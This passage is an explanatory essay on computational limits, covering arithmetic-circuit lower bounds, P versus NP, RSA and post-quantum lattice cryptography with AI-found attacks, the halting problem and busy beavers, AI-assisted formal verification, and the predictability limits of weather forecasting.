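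The number of steps needed for an exact answer could therefore be anywhere in an enormous range. But in 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time method, based on random sampling, that approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries as closely as you like.

### A hard problem solved, and a cost that stays

Proving such limits was a famously hard problem. The question about matrices dated from 1969 and the one about the permanent from 1979. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof that ω is above 2 shocked him more than the exact value of ω, because he had never expected proving this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. On the same evening, OpenAI also settled how many steps are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from the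 1960s, takes about N log N steps. The proof shows that the minimum, in circuits of linear operations, is close to N√(log N).

The assumption that enough computing will solve hard problems held for all three proofs. But two of them show that a calculation will always take many operations, and the third shows how much faster the Fourier transform can become and where the improvement stops. No future computer or more intelligent designer will find an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices in n^2.2 operations for every n, or one of polynomial size for the permanent. Of the three problems, only the permanent is what theorists call intractable. Matrix multiplication's exponent of 9/4 is well within what they call tractable, and is lower than anyone had achieved before October.

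### P versus NP

P versus NP was still open when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on the new proofs on 3 December 2026. Many experts had thought that VP ≠ VNP had to be proved before P versus NP could be settled.

The new methods don't settle the larger question because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, and a proof that the weaker kind can't do something wouldn't necessarily apply to the stronger kind. Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of finding out whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero. You can feed the circuit random numbers, and because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is rarely zero at a random point, a few trials almost always reveal the answer. The corresponding question about a Boolean circuit is whether any input makes its output true. If only one input in 2ⁿ does, a few random trials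 will almost certainly miss it for large n, and the problem is NP-complete even for very simple circuits.

Even a direct translation of the new theorem into Boolean terms would not be enough to separate P from NP. It would show that small circuits with few layers can't count the solutions to problems in NP. The usual way to separate P from NP requires showing that small circuits with any number of layers can't even decide whether a solution exists.

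Zhou reproves a recent theorem by Weis that certain functions need Boolean circuits whose size grows faster than any constant multiple of the input length, and extends it to some versions of SAT. A proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would have to show that the size grows faster than every power of the input length. Zhou also uses related methods to refute the exponential time hypothesis again, so the same theory now produces both faster algorithms and proofs that no faster ones exist.

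Aaronson finds it encouraging that the new proofs about the permanent end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object differing from every item on a list in at least one place. Diagonalization should avoid the natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified in the 1990s. They showed that most known arguments about the limits of Boolean circuits could not be extended to P versus NP unless a widely believed cryptographic assumption was false.

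The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis had lowered Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. He changed his mind much more about when a proof of P ≠ NP will come. On 25 November he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". A day earlier, Fortnow had written that the P versus NP question "remains far out of reach for man or machine". According to 张, Varun Kanade of Oxford University also thinks solving it will need new mathematical methods.

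Fortnow published his view hours before the matrix multiplication bound appeared. That bound is also about arithmetic circuits, so it doesn't answer his objection, and he seems to have the better argument on the technical question. His forecast is less secure, because in August nobody could prove that matrix multiplication needs more than a constant times n² operations, and the method that changed this surprised the experts.

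## Encryption: relying on problems to stay hard

People who design encryption want certain problems to stay hard. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone on the network can read. The key stays secret only because an eavesdropper can't solve a particular mathematical problem in time.

In older systems, the sender and receiver had to share a key before they could exchange secret messages. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, gives the receiver two related keys instead. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key. This requires a problem that is easy to set but hard to solve, so that the receiver can easily create the pair but nobody else can work out the private key from the public one.

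### A small example of RSA

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA system in 1977. It relies on the assumption that large numbers are hard to factor. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the steps are the same with small primes:

1. Choose two primes, 3 and 11, and multiply them to get 33.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Find two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 20, such as 3 and 7.
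4. Publish 33 and 3 as the public key, and keep 7 as the private key.

To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can repeat steps 2 and 3 and find the private key. The sender's and receiver's calculations are still quick when the product has several hundred digits. Raising a number to the power 9,007, for example, takes only 20 multiplications, because each squaring doubles the power. Nobody has published a comparably quick way for ordinary computers to find the primes.

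Nobody has proved that there is no fast method for factoring. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and most theorists doubt that it is, so a fast method could exist even if P differs from NP. RSA also needs factoring to be hard for nearly every key that people generate, not just in the worst case. Even a proof of that might not guarantee that RSA is secure, because there could be a way to decrypt messages without finding the primes.

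### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977, the inventors of RSA offered $100 in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column to the first person to decode a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years. In 1976, the mathematician Richard Guy had written that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers without a special form before the end of the century.

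A team factored RSA-129 on 2 April 1994 with the help of about 600 volunteers. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, takes its title from the decoded message.

Faster computers do not explain why the forecast failed. Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and find the remainder in a billionth of a second. No such machine existed in 1994, and by the team's figures it would have been about 86,000 times as fast as one of their better workstations. The table compares three methods of factoring RSA-129 on both machines. The rho figures extend the team's calculation to RSA-129.

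| Method | One 1994 workstation | Rivest's imaginary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rho method (1975) | about 600 billion billion years | about 7 quadrillion years |
| Elliptic curve method (1985) | more than 15,000 years | two months |
| Quadratic sieve (1981) | 120 years | less than a day |

In 1977, the rho method was probably the fastest factoring method with a published analysis of its running time. Atkins and colleagues suspected that Rivest had used it and miscounted the zeros, which would have made his estimate ten times too high. Rivest could not remember how he had arrived at the estimate. Almost all of the remaining error came from better methods. On the same machine, the quadratic sieve is about five billion billion times as fast as the rho method.

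The volunteers' computers still mattered, because the work would have taken 120 years without them. More than 1,600 machines did most of it in under 220 days, and a supercomputer finished the rest in 45 hours. With the rho method, the same task would have taken roughly three billion billion years.

The team was cautious in its forecast for 512-bit keys, which have 155 digits and were then used by many businesses. Factoring one with the quadratic sieve would have taken about 100 times as much computing as RSA-129, but a newer method, the number field sieve, was already overtaking it. In 1999 another team used the new method to factor a 155-digit number with less than twice the computing used for RSA-129.

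According to doc.surf's *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, the original RSA paper recommended 200-digit keys. A German team factored a 200-digit number in 2005.

### How longer keys help

The largest RSA challenge number factored so far is RSA-260, which has 260 digits. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) credits Eric Lu with factoring it on 3 September 2026. The previous record, the 250-digit RSA-250, was set in February 2020 and took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The standard formula for the number field sieve suggests that RSA-260 takes 2.6 times as much work, or about 7,000 core-years on the same processors. The core-years Lu actually used depend on his hardware and software.

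*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) estimates that factoring RSA-260 is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key, which could take up to 2⁷⁴ guesses. Most websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits. The next table applies the same formula to longer keys and compares the work of an attacker with that of someone decrypting a message with the private key.

| Key length | Work to factor it | Work to decrypt with it |
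|---|---|---|
| 260 digits (862 bits) | 1 | 1 |
| 309 digits (1,024 bits) | about 80 | 1.7 |
| 617 digits (2,048 bits) | about 90 billion | 13 |
| 925 digits (3,072 bits) | about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 45 |

An attacker who could barely factor RSA-260 would need about 36 doublings of computing power to factor a 2,048-bit key, which would take more than 70 years if power doubled every two years. Switching to a 3,072-bit key would add about 22 doublings, or another 44 years at the same rate, while making decryption only about three times slower.

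This works only for future messages. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Someone choosing a key for such a secret has to make a forecast like Rivest's.

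### Shor's algorithm and the move to lattices

Later in 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers. It uses a repeating pattern in remainders. If you divide the powers of 5 by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the same ten repeat. The length of this cycle usually reveals the factors after a little more arithmetic. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long to follow step by step, but a quantum computer could measure its length by making the wrong answers cancel out. The method depends on the regular pattern. Aaronson warns in his blog's motto that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

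Longer keys give almost no protection against Shor's algorithm, because doubling the key length makes both decryption and the attack take about eight times as many steps. The algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, a newer, shorter-key system that many websites use. No existing quantum computer is large enough to threaten real keys, and predictions of when one will be, if ever, vary widely.

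The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and released three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

The lattice problem behind ML-KEM can be written as a set of equations. Suppose the secret is x = 2 and y = 3, and the public key contains these equations:

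3x + 5y = 21
4x + y = 11

Anyone can solve these equations. If the right-hand sides change slightly, to 22 and 10, the solution becomes roughly x = 1.65 and y = 3.41, which still rounds to the secret. With hundreds of unknowns, the small errors build up during the calculation until they hide the answer. Real systems also use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, because otherwise an attacker could average the errors away. A person who knows the secret can easily check that only small errors remain.

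Lattice problems were attractive partly because nobody knew a fast quantum algorithm for them. They also had a theoretical advantage over factoring. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a method for solving random examples of one lattice problem would also solve the hardest examples of another.

The standards use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates many equations, so the keys are much smaller. A medium-strength ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 bytes, while one for FrodoKEM, a similar system without the structure, takes 15,632. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking in 2022 why people didn't accept larger keys, since the structure might help someone find a clever algorithm to break the encryption. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

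### The published lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, or about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice. The number of steps grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If n were 1,024 and the constants were 1, the algorithm would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an exponential-time algorithm.

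Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The algorithm's real constants are enormous, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using it against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far less computation and are still far beyond practical reach.

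The result is asymptotic, like the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks get larger, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep every block at 256 and increase security by adding more blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people already using these standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried change would be a greater risk.

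The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer would break the old systems with far less effort. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

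Anthropic also reported that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the model searched for attacks, and the panel asked AI companies to publish what they attempt and how much effort they put in.

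### The unpublished results

Rumours of something more serious had circulated since at least 25 November, when Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies had unpublished cryptographic results. He was much less confident about what those results were.

On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The next day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also called for a faster transition and a reassessment of earlier projections.

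Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that these weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish their own move, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

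Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which systems are affected. Outside experts have guessed from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to remove several methods but suggests that 3,072-bit RSA may do as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the most common size of elliptic-curve key is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog takes the guidance as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. The guidance is weak evidence for any of these guesses, because it doesn't say that any of these methods has been broken, and the ones it tells operators to remove are not currently approved for the networks it covers.

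### Does the hardness hold?

Factoring is some of the best evidence that a problem can stay hard despite clever attacks. Mathematicians have studied it for about 350 years, and in the last few decades, anyone who found a fast method could have read a great deal of encrypted traffic. Yet the best published method for ordinary computers is still the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. The factoring record rose from 232 digits in 2009 to only 260 in 2026.

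Ciphers that use a single shared key have an even better record. The most common one, AES, has been a standard since 2001. It scrambles data in at least 10 rounds, and in July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a version with 7. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that this attack only modestly improves on one from 2013 and still needs 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Designers of such ciphers can keep adding messy operations until no useful pattern remains. Public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure that lets the owner of the private key reverse the encryption, and people have found only a handful that seem to work.

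Numerical estimates of how hard these systems are to break have been much less reliable. Anthropic's July release also included an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system that nobody had yet deployed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and that the model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, so a version meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps would withstand only about 2⁶⁴. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, far more severely, recovering a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

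Estimates of the computation needed to break a system are based on the best known attack, so new algorithms can only lower them. There would therefore be a long list of downward revisions even if most of the problems really were hard. Conversely, the systems still in use can make the problems look harder than they are, because people abandon the systems that fail.

A new attack matters more if it changes how quickly the work of breaking a system grows with key size. HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling the key size, but the system would lose much of the efficiency that was its main attraction. Longer RSA keys have also been enough to counter every published factoring method for ordinary computers. They would not be enough against Shor's algorithm, and an efficient version of the new lattice algorithm could similarly make longer keys inadequate for systems based on structured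 lattices.

Nobody can rule out an attack of that kind on any public-key system now in use. Green argues that too few people have analysed these problems, even RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Experts had overlooked a way to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, and AI models can now search much more thoroughly. Factoring has had far more attention than 3SUM, so its long survival is better evidence that it is hard. But that evidence supports a forecast that factoring will stay hard for several years much more strongly than a forecast that it will stay hard for 75.

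CIRG recommends designing systems so that users can replace a broken method quickly, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. In one such hybrid, two computers agree on one key using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM, then mix the two keys. An eavesdropper who records the exchange has to break both methods to read it.

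## The halting problem: questions no program can always answer

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Many cases are easy. A program that only prints "hello" will stop, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number won't. But running a program isn't a reliable test, because one that has been running for a year may still stop tomorrow.

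### Turing's proof

Suppose someone has written a perfect predictor. You give it the text of any program, along with an input for that program, and it always replies correctly with "stops" or "runs forever". You could then use it to build another program, called Contrary, which works like this:

1. Contrary takes the text of a program as its input.
2. It runs the predictor to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
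3. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the prediction is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if the predictor outputs "stops" and stops if the predictor outputs "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

Turing's original version dealt with machines that print endless strings of digits, and later authors simplified it to this form. The argument doesn't depend on how fast the predictor runs or how much memory it has, so better hardware can't help.

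### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) that some programs have and others lack. He proved that, for any such property, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program outputs 0 for every input. To find out whether a program P stops, you could write a new program that runs P, throws away the result and then outputs 0. The new program outputs 0 for every input if P stops, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

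Rice's theorem applies to most of what people want to know about software, including whether a program always gives the right answer. Any automatic tool for checking such a property must therefore miss some errors, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. Java compilers, for instance, reject any program in which they can't confirm that a variable has a value before the program uses it, including some programs that would have worked. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, or to questions with a time limit, such as whether it stops within a million steps.

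### Busy beavers

Contrary is an artificial program, so Turing's proof leaves open whether the limit matters for programs not designed to cause trouble. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that shows how soon the limit matters as programs get larger (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

The game uses Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers from Turing's paper. A machine has an endless tape of zeros and a head that reads one square at a time. It also has a few states, each with one rule for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. This machine has two states and starts in state A:

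| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, switch to B | write 1, move left, switch to B |
| B | write 1, move left, switch to A | stop |

It stops on its sixth step, with four ones on the tape. No other two-state machine takes more steps before stopping. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping.

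| States | Possible machines | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 21 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 107 |
| 5 | 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | unknown |

If you knew S(n), you could decide whether a given n-state machine stops by running it for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. A program that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Even an upper bound on S(n) would be enough, so S(n) must eventually outgrow any function a program can compute.

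Each value is still a definite number, and people can try to prove what it is. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states.

### Proving the five-state value

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. To show that it was the winner, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. An online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge started working on this proof in 2022. Most of its contributors had no academic post.

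The proof first shortens the list of machines. It starts with a machine that has no rules and runs it until it needs a rule, then makes a copy for each possible rule and continues running every copy. This avoids separately checking machines that differ only in rules they never use. The proof also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

The group wrote programs called deciders to recognise different ways a machine can run forever. The simplest detect loops. Most of the others look for a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and makes stopping impossible. For example, if a machine's rules always keep a 1 just to the left of its head, and it can stop only when there is a 0 there, it will never stop, even if its tape never looks the same twice.

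The deciders settled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to loop. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof for Coq (now called Rocq), a proof checker similar to Lean. Checking the proof took about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop. The group had needed two years to come up with the deciders and individual proofs, so computing power was not the main obstacle.

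### Six states and Antihydra

Some six-state machines run for so long that nobody could follow them step by step. The current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. In this notation, 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, or 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on. The slightly larger number 10↑↑8.1 is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Until 2022, the record number of steps had only 36,535 digits.

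Other machines may never stop, but proving it seems to require new mathematics. The group identified one of these, Antihydra, in June 2024. It computes a sequence of numbers that starts with 8. If a number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2 to get the next one. If it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine stops only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

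Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the odd ones should never get that far ahead. Blanchard and colleagues treat the sequence as a series of coin tosses and estimate that the chance of Antihydra ever stopping is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But the sequence isn't random, and they warn that a bad model of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine will stop when it provably never does.

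Antihydra resembles the Collatz problem, in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Every starting number tested so far eventually leads to 1, but mathematicians have struggled for decades to prove that every number does. bbchallenge still listed Antihydra as unsolved in early November 2026, along with several six-state machines that pose similar problems. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They admit that such predictions have a poor record, but the earlier ones weren't based on a specific obstacle like Antihydra.

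### A machine that set theory can't settle

Larger machines can encode famous conjectures. A 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

One machine with 748 states lists everything that follows from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does. In that case ZF also can't prove the value of S(748), even though it is a definite whole number.

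Researchers have since reduced the machine to 636 states and then to 432, though in 2025 Blanchard and colleagues described both results as awaiting verification. Aaronson conjectures that ZF fails at 20 states. The true threshold could be anywhere from six upwards.

### What AI changed in 2026

The Busy Beaver Challenge had 1,314 undecided six-state machines in January 2026, counting equivalent machines once, according to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026). By 30 October it had 608. AI systems have helped much more with these machines than they did with the five-state proof, sometimes finding a solution or writing the formal proof on their own.

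AI systems have also become better at the smaller cases. Blanchard and colleagues report that earlier systems had proved 58% of the first 100 steps in a formal proof of the four-state value. In February a user told the Lean community (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved those 100 steps. The published proof was in the model's training data, which makes the result less impressive, although most of its proofs were shorter than the published ones and all but four were different.

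Aaronson reports that in November Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, so the 744-state machine will never stop. These proofs don't conflict with Turing's theorem, because each is about a particular machine. The halting problem would remain undecidable even if there were a proof for Antihydra.

### Proving that particular programs work

A predictor that may output "don't know" causes no contradiction, so people can build useful ones. Termination provers try to show that a program stops by finding a quantity that gets smaller at every step and can't keep shrinking forever. For example, Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both a and b repeatedly replaces the pair with b and the remainder of a divided by b. The second number shrinks each time and can't go below zero, so the method must stop.

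In 2006 Microsoft researchers presented a prover called Terminator, which they used on Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the whole computer. To prove that a program halts, Terminator could combine several shrinking quantities when no single one was enough. Some later provers use SAT solvers to search for such quantities. In 2021 Emre Yolcu, Aaronson and Heule tried this approach on the Collatz conjecture and proved some weaker versions of it, but not the conjecture itself.

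The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory and no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. You could therefore find out whether it stops by waiting long enough. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the wait could be far too long. A proof can avoid the wait by covering many states at once, as the deciders do.

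Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into precise statements about every possible input, and Claude wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq to check.

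EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, far too many to test one by one, but the work took a few weeks. A program that exits normally has stopped, so these would also be termination proofs.

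The proofs are about the compiled machine instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

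These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. RISC-V is much simpler to model than x86, the instruction set in most desktop computers and servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what may be the first published proof about a Linux program's entire execution on x86.

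Claude could not prove some of its targets, and the libraries may still have bugs that the 239 programs don't cover. A library for opening photographs could be proved never to crash and still show the wrong colours. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right statement to prove. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but ordinary software seems much easier to reason about than the worst cases, probably because programmers need to understand it too.

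### Do people escape the limit?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows people can do something no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in 1989. According to the theorem, any consistent program that proves mathematical statements can't prove some true ones, including the statement that the program is consistent. Lucas and Penrose thought a person can see that this statement is true, and so can't just be running the same program.

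But a person doesn't simply see that a complicated system is consistent. Mathematicians who are confident that the 748-state machine will never stop rely on a well-supported belief that ZF has no contradictions. If you give a program the same assumption by adding "ZF is consistent" to its axioms, it can prove that the machine runs forever. There will still be another machine whose halting the program can't settle, but a person would need a further assumption to settle that too.

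People have no advantage in principle at finding proofs either. A program that tried every possible text as a Rocq proof would eventually find any Rocq proof a person could write. This search would take far too long, so insight matters a great deal in practice. The five-state proof needed people to invent the deciders and settle the last 13 machines. AI systems now do some of this work for six states, so that work doesn't seem to require an ability only people have.

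Turing's theorem is about programs, so it doesn't by itself prove that people have the same limit. If the brain uses some process that no program can simulate, a person might do better. But nobody has found such a process, or a person who can reliably solve halting problems that no program can. So far, neither people nor their programs have determined whether Antihydra halts.

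## Weather forecasting: how far ahead more computing can see

A weather forecasting program always finishes, and a ten-day forecast takes only about ten times as many steps as a one-day forecast. Forecasting is hard because the program starts from imperfect measurements, and the errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess.

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe how a numerical forecast works:

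1. Divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind.
2. Use the physics of moving air and heat to calculate how every box changes over the next few minutes.
3. Add an estimate for processes too small for the boxes to show, such as individual clouds.
4. Repeat until the calculation reaches the date of the forecast.

By 2015 a global model calculated the weather at about half a billion points at each time step. Instruments take measurements at only some of these points, so forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation. They take an earlier forecast of current conditions and adjust it until a short run of the model agrees as closely as possible with several hours of observations.

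### A day per decade

Forecasters often score a model on air pressure patterns about five kilometres up, by correlating the predicted departures from normal with the actual ones. They call a forecast useful if the correlation is at least 60%. By this kind of measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), a one-week forecast had become about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980.

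Computing, observations and methods all improved over this period. In statistical estimates, computing accounts for a large share of the gain, but the three are hard to separate because each depends on the others. For example, more computing allows smaller grid boxes and also lets forecasters use more observations.

The same global model covers both hemispheres, but in the 1980s forecasts were clearly worse for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. The gap had nearly closed by about 1999. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to satellite data and to a new method of data assimilation, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced in 1997 after more than ten years of development. A faster computer running the old method on the old observations would not have closed the gap.

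A lack of measurements in one region can badly affect a forecast for another. Researchers traced much of the error in a poor February 2014 forecast for Europe to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its actual weather, the error over Europe six days later fell by about half.

### What a smaller error buys

Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that two almost identical starting states can develop into considerably different ones, even in a very simple system of equations. How fast they separate determines how much a better measurement improves a forecast.

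Suppose errors double every 1.5 days. Cutting the initial error to a tenth then keeps the forecast useful for about five days longer, because the error has to double about 3.3 times to grow back to its old size (2^3.3 is about 10). Cutting it to a hundredth adds ten days, and cutting it to a millionth adds thirty.

Each halving of the initial error adds 1.5 days to the forecast range, just as each doubling of computing power adds one more variable to an exhaustive search. Gaining one day per decade this way would require cutting the initial error by 37% every decade, so the steady progress in forecasts may depend on exponential improvement in their inputs.

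The doubling time is uncertain, though. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, reports that errors in the height of a standard pressure level can double in 1.5 days or less. But forecast errors measured by total energy come mainly from faults in the model, which perfect weather observations would not fix.

If errors always doubled at the same rate, forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they liked by making the initial error small enough.

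### Lorenz's finite sum

In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in a weather forecast grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in a storm system might double in three days, but errors in a single cloud double much faster, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud faster still. These small-scale errors also spread to larger scales.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with an idealised example. Suppose that observations are perfect and a model with 10-kilometre boxes can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Its only errors come from treating the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes pushes these errors down to smaller scales, where they grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

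7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

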